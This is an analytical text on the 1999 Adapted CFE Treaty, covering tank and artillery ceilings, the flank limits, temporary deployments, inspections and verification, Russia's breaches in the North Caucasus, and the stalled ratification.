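The territorial ceiling for tanks is higher than the national ceiling in the first seven states in the table and equal to it in the other 21 states with land in the area. Boese pointed out in *Executive Summary of the Adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* that this reassured Russia, because NATO's enlargement could not raise the permanent total of ground weapons in the new member states.

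The old zones would have offered much less reassurance. Under the 1990 rules, Germany and Poland were both in the central zone, so NATO could have moved thousands of tanks from Germany to Poland's border with Belarus, with Polish consent, without breaking any zone limit. Under the adapted treaty, each country is in effect its own zone.

Foreign equipment does not count toward a country's territorial ceiling if it is there for a peace operation under a UN or OSCE mandate, or if it is in transit and stays no more than 21 days.

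### The host's consent

The 1990 treaty already required a host country's agreement to foreign forces. The adapted treaty makes the rule stricter for treaty-limited equipment. The host must consent explicitly and in advance, and its consent must remain in effect while the equipment is there. The parties must also report to one another whether a host has consented. The only alternative to consent in the text is a UN Security Council resolution.

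President Clinton said on signing that this spoke directly to the interests of Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan (Clinton 1999, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). All four had attached statements about foreign forces to the Flank Document, and the adapted treaty would have given their position legal force.

Dunay considers the rule requiring a host state's prior consent to foreign troops important but not revolutionary, since general international law already forbids a state to station troops in another without its agreement. He sees a danger in consent given afterwards, because occupying powers have in the past helped bring to power governments that then approved the occupation. Requiring consent beforehand excludes this.

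The adapted treaty does less about weapons that no government controls. According to Dunay and Zellner, there were about 300 tanks and more than 300 armoured combat vehicles in Nagorno-Karabakh. A state that cannot control such equipment remains bound by the treaty. Any party may raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, but the text provides no further remedy.

### Raising a ceiling

A state may raise a ceiling only if one or more other states lower theirs by the same amount in the same category. The total for all parties therefore cannot grow unless new states join the treaty. Lowering a ceiling does not by itself free that allowance for others, because the state giving it up has to consent to a particular increase.

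Under the 1990 treaty, states could exchange allowances only within their bloc. The adapted treaty lets Poland take over part of a national ceiling from Belgium or from Belarus. However, it limits how much a state can gain without everyone's approval in each five-year period between review conferences:

| | Every state may add at least | Or this share of its ceiling, if greater | But never more than |
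|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40 | 20 per cent | 150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60 | 20 per cent | 250 |
| Artillery | 20 | 20 per cent | 100 |

For aircraft and helicopters, which have only national ceilings, the maximum increases are 30 and 25.

Norway's national ceiling is 170 tanks. Twenty per cent of that is 34, so the minimum allowance of 40 applies and Norway may raise its ceiling to 210. Twenty per cent of Germany's 3,444 is 688, so Germany may add only the maximum of 150. Slovakia, with a ceiling of 478, may add the full 20 per cent, or 95 tanks, because that figure falls between the minimum and the maximum. The rule favours small armies, since Norway can raise its ceiling by 24 per cent in five years and Germany by only 4 per cent.

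A state must announce any change to its ceilings 90 days ahead. An increase above set amounts is possible only if no other party objects within 60 days. Russia originally wanted every change to require the agreement of all parties. NATO rejected this because its members would have needed Russia's consent to rearrange forces among themselves. The final rule allows modest exchanges between willing states but gives every party a veto over large ones.

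The two kinds of ceiling also constrain each other. Germany could add 150 tanks to its national ceiling without changing its territorial one, but the guaranteed room for its allies' tanks would shrink from 1,260 to 1,110. Norway's national and territorial ceilings for tanks are both 170, so it cannot raise the national ceiling without raising the territorial one.

### Four for one

The 1990 treaty required each bloc to keep some of its ground equipment in storage. NATO's older members gave up this arrangement, and their national ceilings cover all their equipment, with no separate limit for active units. Seven eastern states kept a lower sub-ceiling for active units: Belarus, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine.

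These states may move part of their storage allowance into active units, but for each tank a state adds to its active sub-ceiling, it must lower its national ceiling by four. Its territorial ceiling falls by the same amount.

Ukraine may own 4,080 tanks, of which 3,130 can be in active units and 950 must be in storage. If it raises the active sub-ceiling by 190, it must lower the national ceiling by 760. Both limits are then 3,320, so Ukraine no longer has to store any tanks. It has given up the right to 950 stored tanks in return for 190 more active ones, a ratio of five to one.

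Moving equipment from storage to active units one for one would have let states increase their ready forces without reducing anything. In *CFE Parties Agree on 'Basic Elements' For Negotiating Adaptation Accord* (1997), Boese reported that Russia had much more equipment in storage than NATO and wanted to transfer all of it to active units. Russia argued that the parties had already committed to this when they adopted the Flank Document.

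Russia got better terms than the general four-for-one rule. Between the Tashkent Agreement and the adapted treaty, its limit for active tanks rose by 600 and its limit for active artillery by 400, while its national ceilings fell by only 50 tanks and 100 artillery pieces. Under the general rule, 600 more active tanks would have lowered its national ceiling by 2,400. The increases exactly match Russia's former storage allowance in the southern Leningrad district, so the negotiators apparently converted that allowance in full.

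### The flank without a flank zone

In January 1998 Russia argued that the new system should apply to the flank as it did everywhere else, which would have removed the special limits inside Russian territory. If the parties insisted on keeping those limits, Russia wanted the original 1990 zone with the higher 1996 numbers, but NATO refused both proposals.

Turkey, negotiating on NATO's behalf, then reached a compromise with Russia on 25 January 1999. Russia kept the limits of 1,300 tanks and 1,680 artillery pieces in the smaller flank zone, but its limit for armoured combat vehicles rose from 1,380 to 2,140. In exchange, Russia agreed not to exceed the new figure, even for exercises or temporary deployments.

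Turkey had resisted such concessions for years. According to a Western negotiator quoted by Dunay and Zellner, Russia offered NATO more room in the centre of Europe in return for being allowed more armoured vehicles on the southern flank. Countries with no territory on the flank cared more about the centre, and Turkey wanted a treaty to sign at the Istanbul summit, which it was hosting. Norway was less happy because the limit covers northern and southern Russia together, so Russia could in principle move equipment from the Caucasus to the Norwegian border. Dunay and Zellner thought this highly unlikely while the south was so unstable.

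The adapted treaty does not mention a flank zone, but it keeps the zone's main restrictions in the table of territorial ceilings. As before, only Russia and Ukraine have sub-ceilings for part of their territory:

| Area | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, whole treaty area | 6,350 | 11,280 | 6,315 |
| Of which in the smaller flank zone | 1,300 | 2,140 | 1,680 |
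| Ukraine, whole country | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 |
| Of which in the Odessa region | 400 | 400 | 350 |

Russia and Ukraine gained more freedom than these sub-ceilings suggest. The adapted treaty drops the Flank Document's limits for the original, larger flank zone and its separate limits for Pskov and the other areas removed from that zone. Russia made only a political promise of restraint in Pskov, which borders Estonia and Latvia. Ukraine no longer has a separate quota for Crimea and the other regions that had remained in the flank zone.

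Under a footnote, the Russian and Ukrainian sub-ceilings and the territorial limits of ten countries (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Romania and Turkey) can each rise only if another of these twelve limits falls. Norway could therefore raise its territorial limit by 40 tanks if Greece lowered its own by 40, but not if Germany did.

The twelve territorial limits add up to 10,120 tanks. This is close to the 10,400, including stored tanks, that the 1990 treaty allowed the two blocs together on the flanks, although the area was larger then. The footnote keeps the sum from rising but does not stop a flank state from giving part of its allowance to a country elsewhere, so the total can fall.

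Some flank countries resented their status. Romania argued that a country where allies could send only small temporary reinforcements had a worse chance of joining NATO, but it dropped the complaint when NATO denied this.

In July 1999 the US delegation calculated that Russia's active forces in the flank zone exceeded its existing limits by 159 tanks and 1,512 armoured combat vehicles. Dunay and Zellner conclude that Russia had already set aside the 1996 rules and was relying on the March agreement before its limits became law. They warn that a breach must not become the basis for further demands, as had arguably happened with the Flank Document.

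### Ceilings above the armies

The national ceilings for tanks add up to 35,574, or 11 per cent less than the 40,000 that the two blocs could have held in 1990. All of the reduction came from NATO. The alliance had never assigned 858 of the 20,000 tanks it was originally allowed to any member, and its members, including the three new ones, gave up another 3,568. The United States gave up 2,194 of these. Outside NATO, the only change was that Russia transferred an allowance of 50 tanks to Kazakhstan.

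These reductions did not require NATO as a whole to remove any equipment. The table compares the old and new limits of NATO's 19 members with their holdings in January 1999. The old limits and the holdings come from the Arms Control Association, and the new limits come from the signed agreement.

| NATO's 19 members | Limits before adaptation | New national ceilings | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
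| Tanks | 22,664 | 19,096 | 16,540 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 35,039 | 31,787 | 25,185 |
| Artillery | 21,503 | 19,529 | 16,403 |
| Combat aircraft | 7,532 | 7,273 | 4,587 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,288 | 2,282 | 1,367 |

NATO lowered its total limits from 89,026 items of equipment to 79,967, a reduction that Boese acknowledged amounted to a "paper cut". NATO held only about 64,100 items, so the new ceilings were still a quarter above its actual forces, and the United States could have more than doubled its 846 tanks in Europe.

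He also gave the main reply, that a lower ceiling reduces how far the alliance can build up later, which was Russia's concern. Adaptation cut the number of tanks NATO could lawfully add from 6,124 to 2,556. A state planning its defence for the next ten years has reason to care about that figure as well as the tanks its neighbours have today.

The reply is weaker for an alliance that keeps growing. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia later joined NATO, and by 2007 the adapted ceilings of the NATO members in the treaty totalled 92,678 items of equipment, according to the Arms Control Association. No state's ceiling had risen, but NATO's combined allowance was higher than before adaptation. Russia's proposed cap would have prevented this increase, and the signed agreement contained no substitute for it.

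The territorial ceilings partly made up for the missing cap by limiting how much of NATO's ground equipment could be permanently based in any one country, though they did not limit how strong NATO could become. They were tightest where Russia was most worried. Belarus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine promised not to raise their ceilings, and Boese noted that the further cuts promised by Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic would require them to destroy actual equipment.

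Dunay and Zellner were still disappointed. They thought the combination of national and territorial ceilings was sound, but that the parties had weakened its stabilising effect with so many exceptions. The largest were the temporary deployments that the United States had insisted on.

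## Allowing temporary deployments above a ceiling

The adapted treaty set Norway's national and territorial ceilings at 170 tanks each. Without an exception, Norway could not have kept its army at full strength and admitted even one British tank for an exercise. Iceland's limit was zero. Countries that rely on allies for reinforcement need a way to exceed a location limit temporarily, and the parties provided one in both 1990 and 1999. But if the extra forces can be large and stay as long as the countries sending them like, the limit restrains very little.

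### The flank allowance of 1990

The 1990 treaty had such an exception only for the flank zone. Under the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each bloc could temporarily send 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces above its flank ceiling into the territory of its own members. The extra tanks came to about 10 per cent of the flank ceiling of 4,700. No country could receive more than a third of the total allowance, or 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, so NATO could have used the full amount only by spreading it over at least three of its four flank members.

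By the time a deployment began, the sending and receiving states had to tell the other parties how much equipment it involved, and they had to notify them again within 30 days of the equipment's withdrawal. They did not have to explain why the equipment was there or when it would leave. The negotiators were much stricter about stored equipment, which states normally had to return to its storage site within 42 days of removing it.

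### What "temporary" meant

The lack of a time limit became a problem after 1991, because some of the countries that could host Russian forces under this rule did not want them. The Flank Document nevertheless encouraged Russia to use the rule, and Senator Jesse Helms warned in the Congressional Record that Russia's talks with possible hosts could lead to Russian military bases on their territory.

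The Senate made the administration adopt a definition of temporary deployment. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Congress on Conditions to the Flank Document*, certified that the United States understood the term to mean a deployment lasting days, weeks or at most several months, "but not years". His government had told all the other parties this, and it promised to seek rules requiring any state that used the provision to declare the deployment's purpose and intended duration.

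Georgia wanted a similar clarification and had refused to discuss most deployments until the parties defined the term. Ukraine was concerned instead about the Eastern group's shared allowance of 459 tanks, because the more of it Russia used, the less remained for others. Ukraine declared that the Flank Document did not restrict its own right to deploy equipment temporarily in the smaller flank zone.

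Russia accepted none of these readings. In a note of 14 May 1997, which Overheid.nl reproduces, it stated that other countries' interpretations had no effect on its rights under the Flank Document. It added that the Flank Document did not prejudice its bilateral agreements on stationing forces abroad in the flank zone.

A year later NATO proposed allowing temporary deployments throughout the treaty area but did not define "temporary", an omission that Dunay and Zellner say was deliberate. The United States, which had insisted in 1997 that "temporary" could not mean years, had become NATO's leading advocate of flexibility. A fixed time limit would have applied to American forces in Poland as well as to Russian forces in Georgia, which may explain why the American definition was not included in the treaty.

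### The rules of 1999

Article VII of the adapted treaty, in the signed text from the OSCE, sets two limits on how far exercises and temporary deployments may exceed a state's territorial ceilings. Any country with land in the treaty area may normally host up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces above its ceiling, roughly the equipment of a brigade. In "exceptional circumstances", some may host three times as much: 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces. The parties did not define exceptional circumstances, so the host and the sending state decide for themselves whether they exist.

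Exercises and deployments count against the same allowance. A country already hosting 100 extra tanks on a basic deployment can host only 53 more for an exercise, unless it moves to the exceptional level.

An exercise that keeps a state above its ceiling for more than 42 days becomes a temporary deployment. The rule also covers successive exercises, so a state cannot avoid it by running them under different names. The parties did not specify whether the count restarts if the state briefly returns below its ceiling.

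The table compares these exceptions with those for transit and peace operations.

| Reason for the extra equipment | Most tanks above the ceiling | Time limit | First notice to the other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 153 or 459, depending on the country | 42 days, then it counts as a deployment | 42 days before the country exceeds its ceiling |
| Basic deployment | 153 | None | By the day the country exceeds its ceiling |
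| Exceptional deployment | 459 | None | By the day the country exceeds its ceiling |
| Transit | No limit on the way | 21 days in one country, 42 days in all | By the day of entry into the first country |
| Peace operation | No limit | Set by the mandate | Within five days of the start |

The short notice for deployments suits a crisis, when a threatened country cannot wait six weeks for help. But neighbours may learn of an extra brigade only on the day it takes the host over its ceiling. A state that wanted to move forces quickly could avoid the 42 days' notice required for an exercise by calling the operation a deployment.

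In return, the states involved must give the Joint Consultative Group an explanatory report within 21 days and update it every two months until the host is back under its ceiling. They must also normally send all parties updated data every 90 days, and report any further increase of 30 tanks, 30 armoured combat vehicles or 10 artillery pieces within five days. These rules give the United States much of the disclosure it had promised the Senate in 1997.

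When a deployment goes above the lower level, the Dutch government, as the treaty's depositary, must also call a conference of all the parties, which must open within seven days and lasts up to 48 hours unless everyone agrees otherwise. The host and the sending state must explain the circumstances, and the chairman of the Joint Consultative Group informs two standing bodies of the OSCE. The other parties can question the deployment and embarrass the governments responsible, but they cannot end it.

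An exercise alone, however large, does not trigger a conference. But if an exercise and a deployment together take a country past the lower level, any party may request a conference.

### Transit and peace operations

Without an exemption for transit, a country in the middle of Europe could break its ceiling by letting an allied division cross its territory. The time limits are meant to stop a unit from settling along the route. Equipment on its way to a country inside the treaty area must also fit under that country's ceiling, or its allowance for temporary deployments, when it arrives. The parties set no limit on the amount of equipment in transit out of the area. Any party can ask about a transit in the Joint Consultative Group, and the states involved must answer within seven days.

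The exemption for peace operations has no numerical limit, but unlike ordinary deployments, these operations need a resolution or decision of the UN Security Council or the OSCE. The equipment may stay only as long as is consistent with that decision. Russia and three NATO members, the United States, Britain and France, can veto Security Council resolutions, and the OSCE decides by consensus. Either side could therefore block the other from using the exemption.

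### Who was held to the lower level

The ten countries whose treaty territory had lain wholly in the old flank zone, from Norway to Azerbaijan, could never use the exceptional level. The same restriction applied to the flank part of Russia and to Ukraine's Odessa region. The other 18 countries with land in the treaty area, including Russia and Ukraine for their territory as a whole, could exceed their ceilings by up to 459 tanks.

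Even the lower level allowed more tanks in total than the 1990 rule. The parties had dropped the limit of 459 extra tanks for each bloc's whole flank, so NATO's four flank members could now receive 153 each, or 612 in all.

Russia and Ukraine could also use the exception for their own forces. Russia could temporarily raise its flank holdings from 1,300 to 1,453 tanks and from 1,680 to 1,820 artillery pieces by moving equipment from elsewhere in the country. It could not do this with armoured combat vehicles, because it had given up that right in its deal with Turkey in return for the higher limit of 2,140.

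The exchange suited Russia. It gained permanent room for 760 more armoured combat vehicles, slightly more than the 723 allowed in an exceptional temporary deployment, and gave up the right to add 241 temporarily. Turkey and Norway gained a firm ceiling. Russia needed these vehicles more than any other equipment for a war in the Caucasus, and allowing another 241 on top of 2,140 would have made the concession to Russia larger.

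### Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary

The dispute over temporary deployments mainly concerned NATO's three new members, whose territorial ceilings equaled their national ceilings. The table shows how many tanks each could have on its territory under the ceilings signed in 1999.

| | Territorial ceiling | With a basic deployment | With an exceptional deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,883 | 2,189 |
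| Czech Republic | 957 | 1,110 | 1,416 |
| Hungary | 835 | 988 | 1,294 |
| **Total** | **3,522** | **3,981** | **4,899** |

If all three used the exceptional level at once, they could host 1,377 tanks above their ceilings, an increase of 39 per cent. The treaty does not forbid this. In the negotiations, the United States held that exceptional deployments should be possible in every country at the same time.

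However, the exception applies only to territorial ceilings. The visiting tanks would still count against their owners' national ceilings, so a deployment changes where equipment may be without raising the total that the parties may own in the treaty area. The United States had 846 tanks in Europe in January 1999 and a national ceiling of 1,812, so it could have brought over another 966. That is enough for two exceptional deployments, but to fill all three, NATO would also have had to use tanks already in Europe.

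NATO wanted to be able to defend its new members as it did its old ones. Senator Richard Lugar had warned in the Congressional Record in 1997 that legal limits on stationing equipment on the new members' territory could make them second-class members in practice. He suggested that rules for exercises and emergency deployments might solve the problem. The alternative was permanent garrisons, but NATO had already said it did not plan substantial ones, so it had more reason to want the right to send forces quickly to exposed members.

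Russia accepted basic deployments but at first rejected exceptional ones, which Boese equates to two NATO divisions. It was concerned about how the different allowances might add up. For a meeting with NATO in July 1998, Admiral Kuznetsov calculated how much the alliance could add in the three countries if it filled all the unused room under their ceilings, raised those ceilings as far as the proposed rules allowed and deployed the maximum temporarily. He arrived at 1,799 tanks, 4,142 armoured combat vehicles and 2,142 artillery pieces. The treaty was supposed to rule out worst cases like this one. In October, Russia offered to accept twice the basic level, or 306 tanks, if NATO used the unused room under the ceilings first.

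As a compromise, Germany wanted exceptional deployments to be added to the equipment actually in a country instead of to its ceiling. If Poland had only 1,600 tanks on its territory, for instance, the maximum would have been 2,059 instead of 2,189. The United States and some smaller NATO members objected because they feared this would restrict reinforcements. In December 1998, NATO ministers promised only restraint, in a non-binding statement.

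Ceiling cuts won Russia over in March 1999. Dunay and Zellner estimate that these cuts, together with several countries' promises not to raise their ceilings, offset a good half of the extra room. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland also promised to count exceptional deployments from their actual holdings until the adapted treaty entered into force, so Germany's idea survived as a temporary political commitment.

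### No date for leaving

The host and the sending state must declare how long they expect a deployment to last, but they may declare any length and face no penalty if it lasts longer. The only firm way to end a deployment is for the host to withdraw its consent. This protects a host that wants the forces to leave, but not a neighbour that feels threatened by forces the host is happy to keep.

One reporting rule suggests that the negotiators expected some deployments to last for years. For deployments at or below the lower level, the states involved can skip the 21-day notification and the 90-day updates if they declare the equipment at its temporary location in the annual data exchange "and thereafter in each annual information exchange". The two-monthly reports to the Joint Consultative Group would continue.

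Even before the adapted treaty was signed, Russia and Georgia used "temporary deployment" to describe an amount of equipment without fixing how long it could stay. In the *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* of 17 November 1999, Georgia agreed to let Russia keep a "basic temporary deployment" at its existing bases in Batumi and Akhalkalaki, and the two governments left the duration to talks the following year. Russia then had 141 tanks, 481 armoured combat vehicles and 166 artillery pieces in Georgia, so it had to remove 240 vehicles and 26 artillery pieces to reach the basic level. Moldova, by contrast, renounced its right to receive temporary deployments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Act of CFE*.

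Rotation raises the same difficulty because the ceilings count equipment, so one brigade could replace another indefinitely while the host stayed above its limit. Alexander Grushko, who led Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna in 1998, later objected, as ambassador to NATO, to the alliance's plans for an extra armoured brigade in the east. According to TASS's *NATO envoy*, he said that "an indefinite rotation is in no way different from permanent deployment". He was accusing NATO of breaking its 1997 pledge on combat forces, but Article VII would not have given him a stronger argument.

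There is a serious case for leaving the end date open. Nobody knows at the start how long a crisis will last, and with a fixed deadline an opponent would know when the reinforcements had to leave. A deadline that the sending state could extend on its own would add little to the reports it already has to make. If the other parties had to approve an extension, Russia could veto one needed to defend Poland, and NATO could veto one for a Russian deployment in Belarus.

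The parties could have avoided this choice by counting long deployments as permanent. After a year, say, the equipment would have had to fit under the host's ordinary territorial ceiling. The host could have made room by reducing its own forces or by persuading another state to transfer part of its ceiling. Under the existing transfer rules, no other party can veto an increase of up to 150 tanks. NATO could still have reinforced Poland quickly, but keeping the forces there would eventually have required some country to give up part of its allowance. Russia would have faced the same requirement for any equipment it kept in Georgia above Georgia's ceiling.

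## Checking a limit that depends on location

To check a limit on a state's total holdings, the other parties had to know how many tanks it had in the treaty area. To check a zone limit, they also had to know where those tanks were on a particular day. If Russia sent 300 tanks by rail from Moscow to Stavropol, its total stayed the same but its holdings in the flank zone rose by 300.

The date matters because tanks move, so inspectors who count one garrison on Monday and another on Thursday may count the same tanks twice or miss those on a train in between. Information about location also goes out of date much faster than information about totals, because a brigade can change zones in days, while a state needs years to build thousands of tanks. Most of the zone limits covered only active units, so the parties also had to know which tanks were in storage.

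### Declarations and notices

Under the treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each state sent all the others a full account of its forces every 15 December, with figures valid for 1 January. The common date prevented double counting, at least on paper. For every brigade, regiment and separately located battalion with treaty-limited equipment, the state gave the peacetime location, with coordinates, and the number of items of each type. It also gave its totals for each zone, so the others could add up the figures for the sites and compare the sums with those totals.

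States kept the declaration up to date through two kinds of notice. They had to announce a permanent change in the structure of their forces 42 days ahead, and report a change of 10 per cent or more in a unit's assigned equipment within five days. Neither rule clearly covered a brigade that left its base for a few months with all its equipment, because its structure and assigned holdings stayed the same.

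Storage sites were easier to monitor. Each had a continuous fence and no more than three gates, so inspectors had a fixed area to count and few exits to watch. A state had to give 42 days' notice of a removal and say what would leave, where it would go, why, and when it would return. For repairs, it could remove about 10 per cent of the items in each category at a site without notice, up to a maximum of ten. Equipment removed under these rules still counted as stored, so the 550 tanks that a bloc could have out on notice did not count against any limit on active units, though the other side would have known about them in advance.

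### Inspections

The *Protocol on Inspection* gave each state the right to check these declarations on site. Inspectors usually examined one brigade, regiment, separate battalion or storage site at a time. A team of up to nine people gave 36 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but did not name the site until between one and 16 hours after landing. The host then normally had nine hours to get the team there. The host could not refuse an inspection, and could delay it only because of events beyond its control or because other teams were already at work.

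Nine hours is long enough to drive a tank battalion out of its barracks, so the parties required the host state to explain any difference from its latest declaration. It had to say where any missing tanks were, and where any extra tanks had come from, when they had arrived and how long they would stay. If the difference exceeded 15 per cent, inspectors could go directly to the place the host had named. They could therefore follow equipment from one site to another, which a check on totals alone would rarely require.

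Inspectors could enter any building where treaty-limited equipment was routinely present. The host could keep them out of buildings with no entrance wider than two metres, which is too narrow for a tank.

Outside declared sites, a state could request a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometres and no more than 16 kilometres across. The host had two hours to accept or refuse. If it refused, it had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment. A refusal did not count against the inspectors' quota, and they could choose another place. But a state that hid tanks in a forest could lawfully keep inspectors away from them, though refusing would arouse suspicion.

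The quotas depended on how many units and sites a state had declared:

| Period | Inspections a state had to accept, as a share of its declared units and sites | Of which challenge inspections, at most |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days after entry into force | 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Each year of the three-year reduction period | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Next 120 days | 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
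| Each year after that | 15 per cent | 23 per cent |

In a year, no state could carry out more than half of the inspections another state had to accept, or inspect a member of its own bloc more than five times. Without these limits, allies could have protected one another by using up the quota themselves.

A state with 400 declared units and sites would have to accept 60 inspections a year. Suppose it hides surplus tanks at 20 of them, and that inspectors choose at random and always recognise a surplus. If the tanks stay all year, inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 20. If the tanks are there for only a month, during which inspectors make five visits, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. Real inspectors chose their sites with the help of satellite images and other intelligence, so they probably did better. But inspections under the quotas were clearly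 much more likely to detect large, lasting violations than brief ones.

According to IFSH, the parties had carried out almost 4,000 inspections by about 1999, or roughly ten a week. Few of the results are public, because the protocol forbids disclosure without the inspecting state's consent.

### Russia's excess in the North Caucasus

The second Chechen war, which began in 1999, produced the largest recorded breach of a zone limit after the Flank Document took full effect. The United States calculated that Russia was already over the limit that July. In October a State Department spokesman confirmed that Russia was over by "many, many hundreds" of armoured combat vehicles and said it had been over for a long time, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Russian CFE Treaty Violations in Chechnya* (1999).

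Russia told the other parties that it had exceeded the limits, and Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, promised to return to them once conditions allowed. The table shows the holdings Russia reported for the smaller flank zone, taken from Lachowski (2002), *Conventional arms control*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook.

| | Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured combat vehicles above the limit in force | Tanks | Artillery |
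|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in force, from the Flank Document | 1,380 | – | 1,300 | 1,680 |
| Limit in the Adapted CFE Treaty, not in force | 2,140 | – | 1,300 | 1,680 |
| October 1999 | 3,534 | 2,154 | 1,493 | 1,985 |
| July 2000 | 3,017 | 1,637 | 1,442 | 1,857 |
| November 2000 | 2,790 | 1,410 | 1,327 | 1,746 |
| May 2001 | 2,246 | 866 | 1,304 | 1,609 |
| January 2002 | 2,044 | 664 | 1,294 | 1,557 |

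When Russia announced in January 2002 that it was back within the agreed limits, it met only those in the adapted treaty. It still exceeded the limit in the Flank Document, which remained in force, by 664 armoured combat vehicles, or 48 per cent. Russia had removed 1,490 of the 2,154 surplus vehicles it reported in October 1999, and the adapted treaty, signed that November, raised the limit enough to allow the rest.

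The choice of limit also affected the data Russia reported. According to Lachowski (2001), in *Conventional arms control*, Russia arranged its reports as if the adapted treaty's higher limits applied, but did not fully follow that treaty's stricter reporting rules. It also brought equipment into the treaty area from beyond the Urals as "temporarily deployed" without properly explaining the movements. Other governments therefore doubted its figures for both its total holdings and the flank. At the review conference in May 2001, the American representative said that Russia had to remove the excess "in a way that Treaty partners can readily understand and verify".

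Inspectors could do little to settle these doubts while the fighting continued. Dunay points out that forces in Chechnya moved too often for reliable reporting and that nobody could guarantee inspectors' safety there, so Russia's own figures were the only source. Accounts differ on whether Russia allowed inspections after its announcement. SIPRI reported in 2003 that Russia had hosted numerous inspections to verify its data, while Dunay wrote at about the same time that it had not yet granted the inspections other states had requested. Both could be right if inspectors visited garrisons elsewhere in the flank zone but not the war zone.

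The other parties had little trouble establishing that Russia had exceeded its limit. An excess of 2,000 armoured vehicles was too large to hide for long, which may be one reason Russia reported it. But the other parties had no means of forcing Russia to remove the vehicles. The treaty has no penalties, and in the Joint Consultative Group Russia could block any decision against itself. The other states could ask for more data and refuse to ratify the adapted treaty, and the NATO members did both.

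This pressure may have encouraged the reductions, but the war strongly influenced their pace. In January 2001 Putin announced a plan to cut the army's presence in Chechnya to a division of 15,000 men, but gave no timetable. In early May he halted the withdrawal because of the fighting. The number of armoured combat vehicles fell by 544 between November 2000 and May 2001, but by only 202 in the following eight months.

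Armenia and Azerbaijan also exceeded their limits openly, and their own reports showed the violations to the other parties for more than four years. Azerbaijan declared 285 tanks and 835 armoured combat vehicles for 1995, when its limit was 220 of each. According to SIPRI, it did not meet all its limits until the start of 2000, and Armenia took a year longer.

### Equipment that no party declared

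Verification depended on a government that controlled the equipment, reported it and escorted the inspectors. Separatist forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, in Transnistria in eastern Moldova, and in Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia held tanks and guns that no treaty party declared.

The parties knew that equipment was missing because the totals did not match. In 2000 the eight successor states were still 1,970 items short of the number of Soviet weapons they had to destroy or convert, and SIPRI gave the same figure in 2003. Most of these weapons were probably derelict or held by rebels in the Caucasus. Since the figure is a difference between two totals, it does not show how many items were in each region or how many still worked.

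Azerbaijan, one side in the conflict, gave an estimate for Nagorno-Karabakh in April 1997, when its deputy defence minister told the Joint Consultative Group that Armenia had 253 tanks, 278 armoured combat vehicles and 298 artillery pieces there. Armenia and Azerbaijan were each limited to 220, 220 and 285. If Azerbaijan was right, the undeclared force in this one region exceeded the total that either state could lawfully hold in all three categories. These 829 items could have decided a war between the two neighbours, though they hardly affected the balance across Europe.

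Azerbaijan had an interest in a high figure, which inspectors could not easily check. A unit outside a party's armed forces was not subject to declared-site inspection. A state could request a challenge inspection, but the host had to transport the inspectors and guarantee their safety, which Azerbaijan could not do in territory it had lost. It also could not give a credible assurance about what was there. In July 1997 the parties agreed on procedures for visits to assess such equipment, but the gap of 1,970 items remained. They concluded that only political settlements in these regions could resolve the problem.

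The parties also missed a large transfer between two states that did submit declarations. In 1997 the Russian parliament reported that the Russian military had illegally sent Armenia about $1 billion worth of weapons between 1993 and 1996. The weapons reportedly included 84 tanks, 50 infantry fighting vehicles and 90 artillery pieces, yet Armenia's data showed no deliveries from Russia after 1993. Inspectors who visited the Russian bases in Armenia in 1999 found that the equipment there matched the declarations, but their visits did not account for weapons that had gone elsewhere.

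### After December 2007

Russia suspended implementation of the treaty on 12 December 2007, three days before its next annual declaration was due. Its last full declaration under the normal timetable described its forces as of 1 January 2007. The other parties stopped receiving its detailed lists of units and sites and its notices of changes. They could also no longer carry out treaty inspections on its territory, so if 30 tanks were missing from a Russian base, they could not ask the commander why and then look for them.

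The loss reduced knowledge of where equipment was more than knowledge of how much there was. In 2009 the declaration for 2007 was still a reasonable guide to how many tanks Russia had, because a large change would have taken time and been hard to conceal, but it was a poor guide to how many were in the North Caucasus. Satellites could still photograph vehicles in the open, but inspectors on the ground had also been able to check what was inside sheds and whether a parked tank belonged to an active unit, which satellite images could not show or could not show easily.

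According to *Corrected Copy*, a cable from the US mission to the OSCE (USOSCE), the data exchange continued, and participation was high in December 2008. The exchange still revealed violations, since some of Azerbaijan's declared holdings were again above the treaty's limits.

Russia also remained part of a separate yearly data exchange under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among the OSCE states. According to a US cable published by Scoop, however, it gave notice in December 2009 that its data would be late. The Vienna Document puts no ceilings on equipment, so its data could not show a breach of one. It had also failed to provide information about the Caucasus during the first Chechen war, when Russia did not notify the other states of the forces it sent there, arguing that it was defending its own territory.

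## Making ratification depend on troop withdrawals

NATO governments at first refused to ratify the adapted treaty because Russia had too many armoured vehicles in the North Caucasus. In January 2002 Russia announced that it was within the new limits there, but NATO governments still did not ratify, because they now wanted Russia to carry out the promises it had made in Istanbul about its forces in Georgia and Moldova. Russia kept some of these promises and not others, and no NATO member ever ratified the treaty.

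### Thirty ratifications

Under Article 31 of the agreement, in the text published by the OSCE, the adapted treaty would enter into force ten days after all 30 signatories had deposited their ratifications with the Dutch government, so any one of them could block it by not ratifying.

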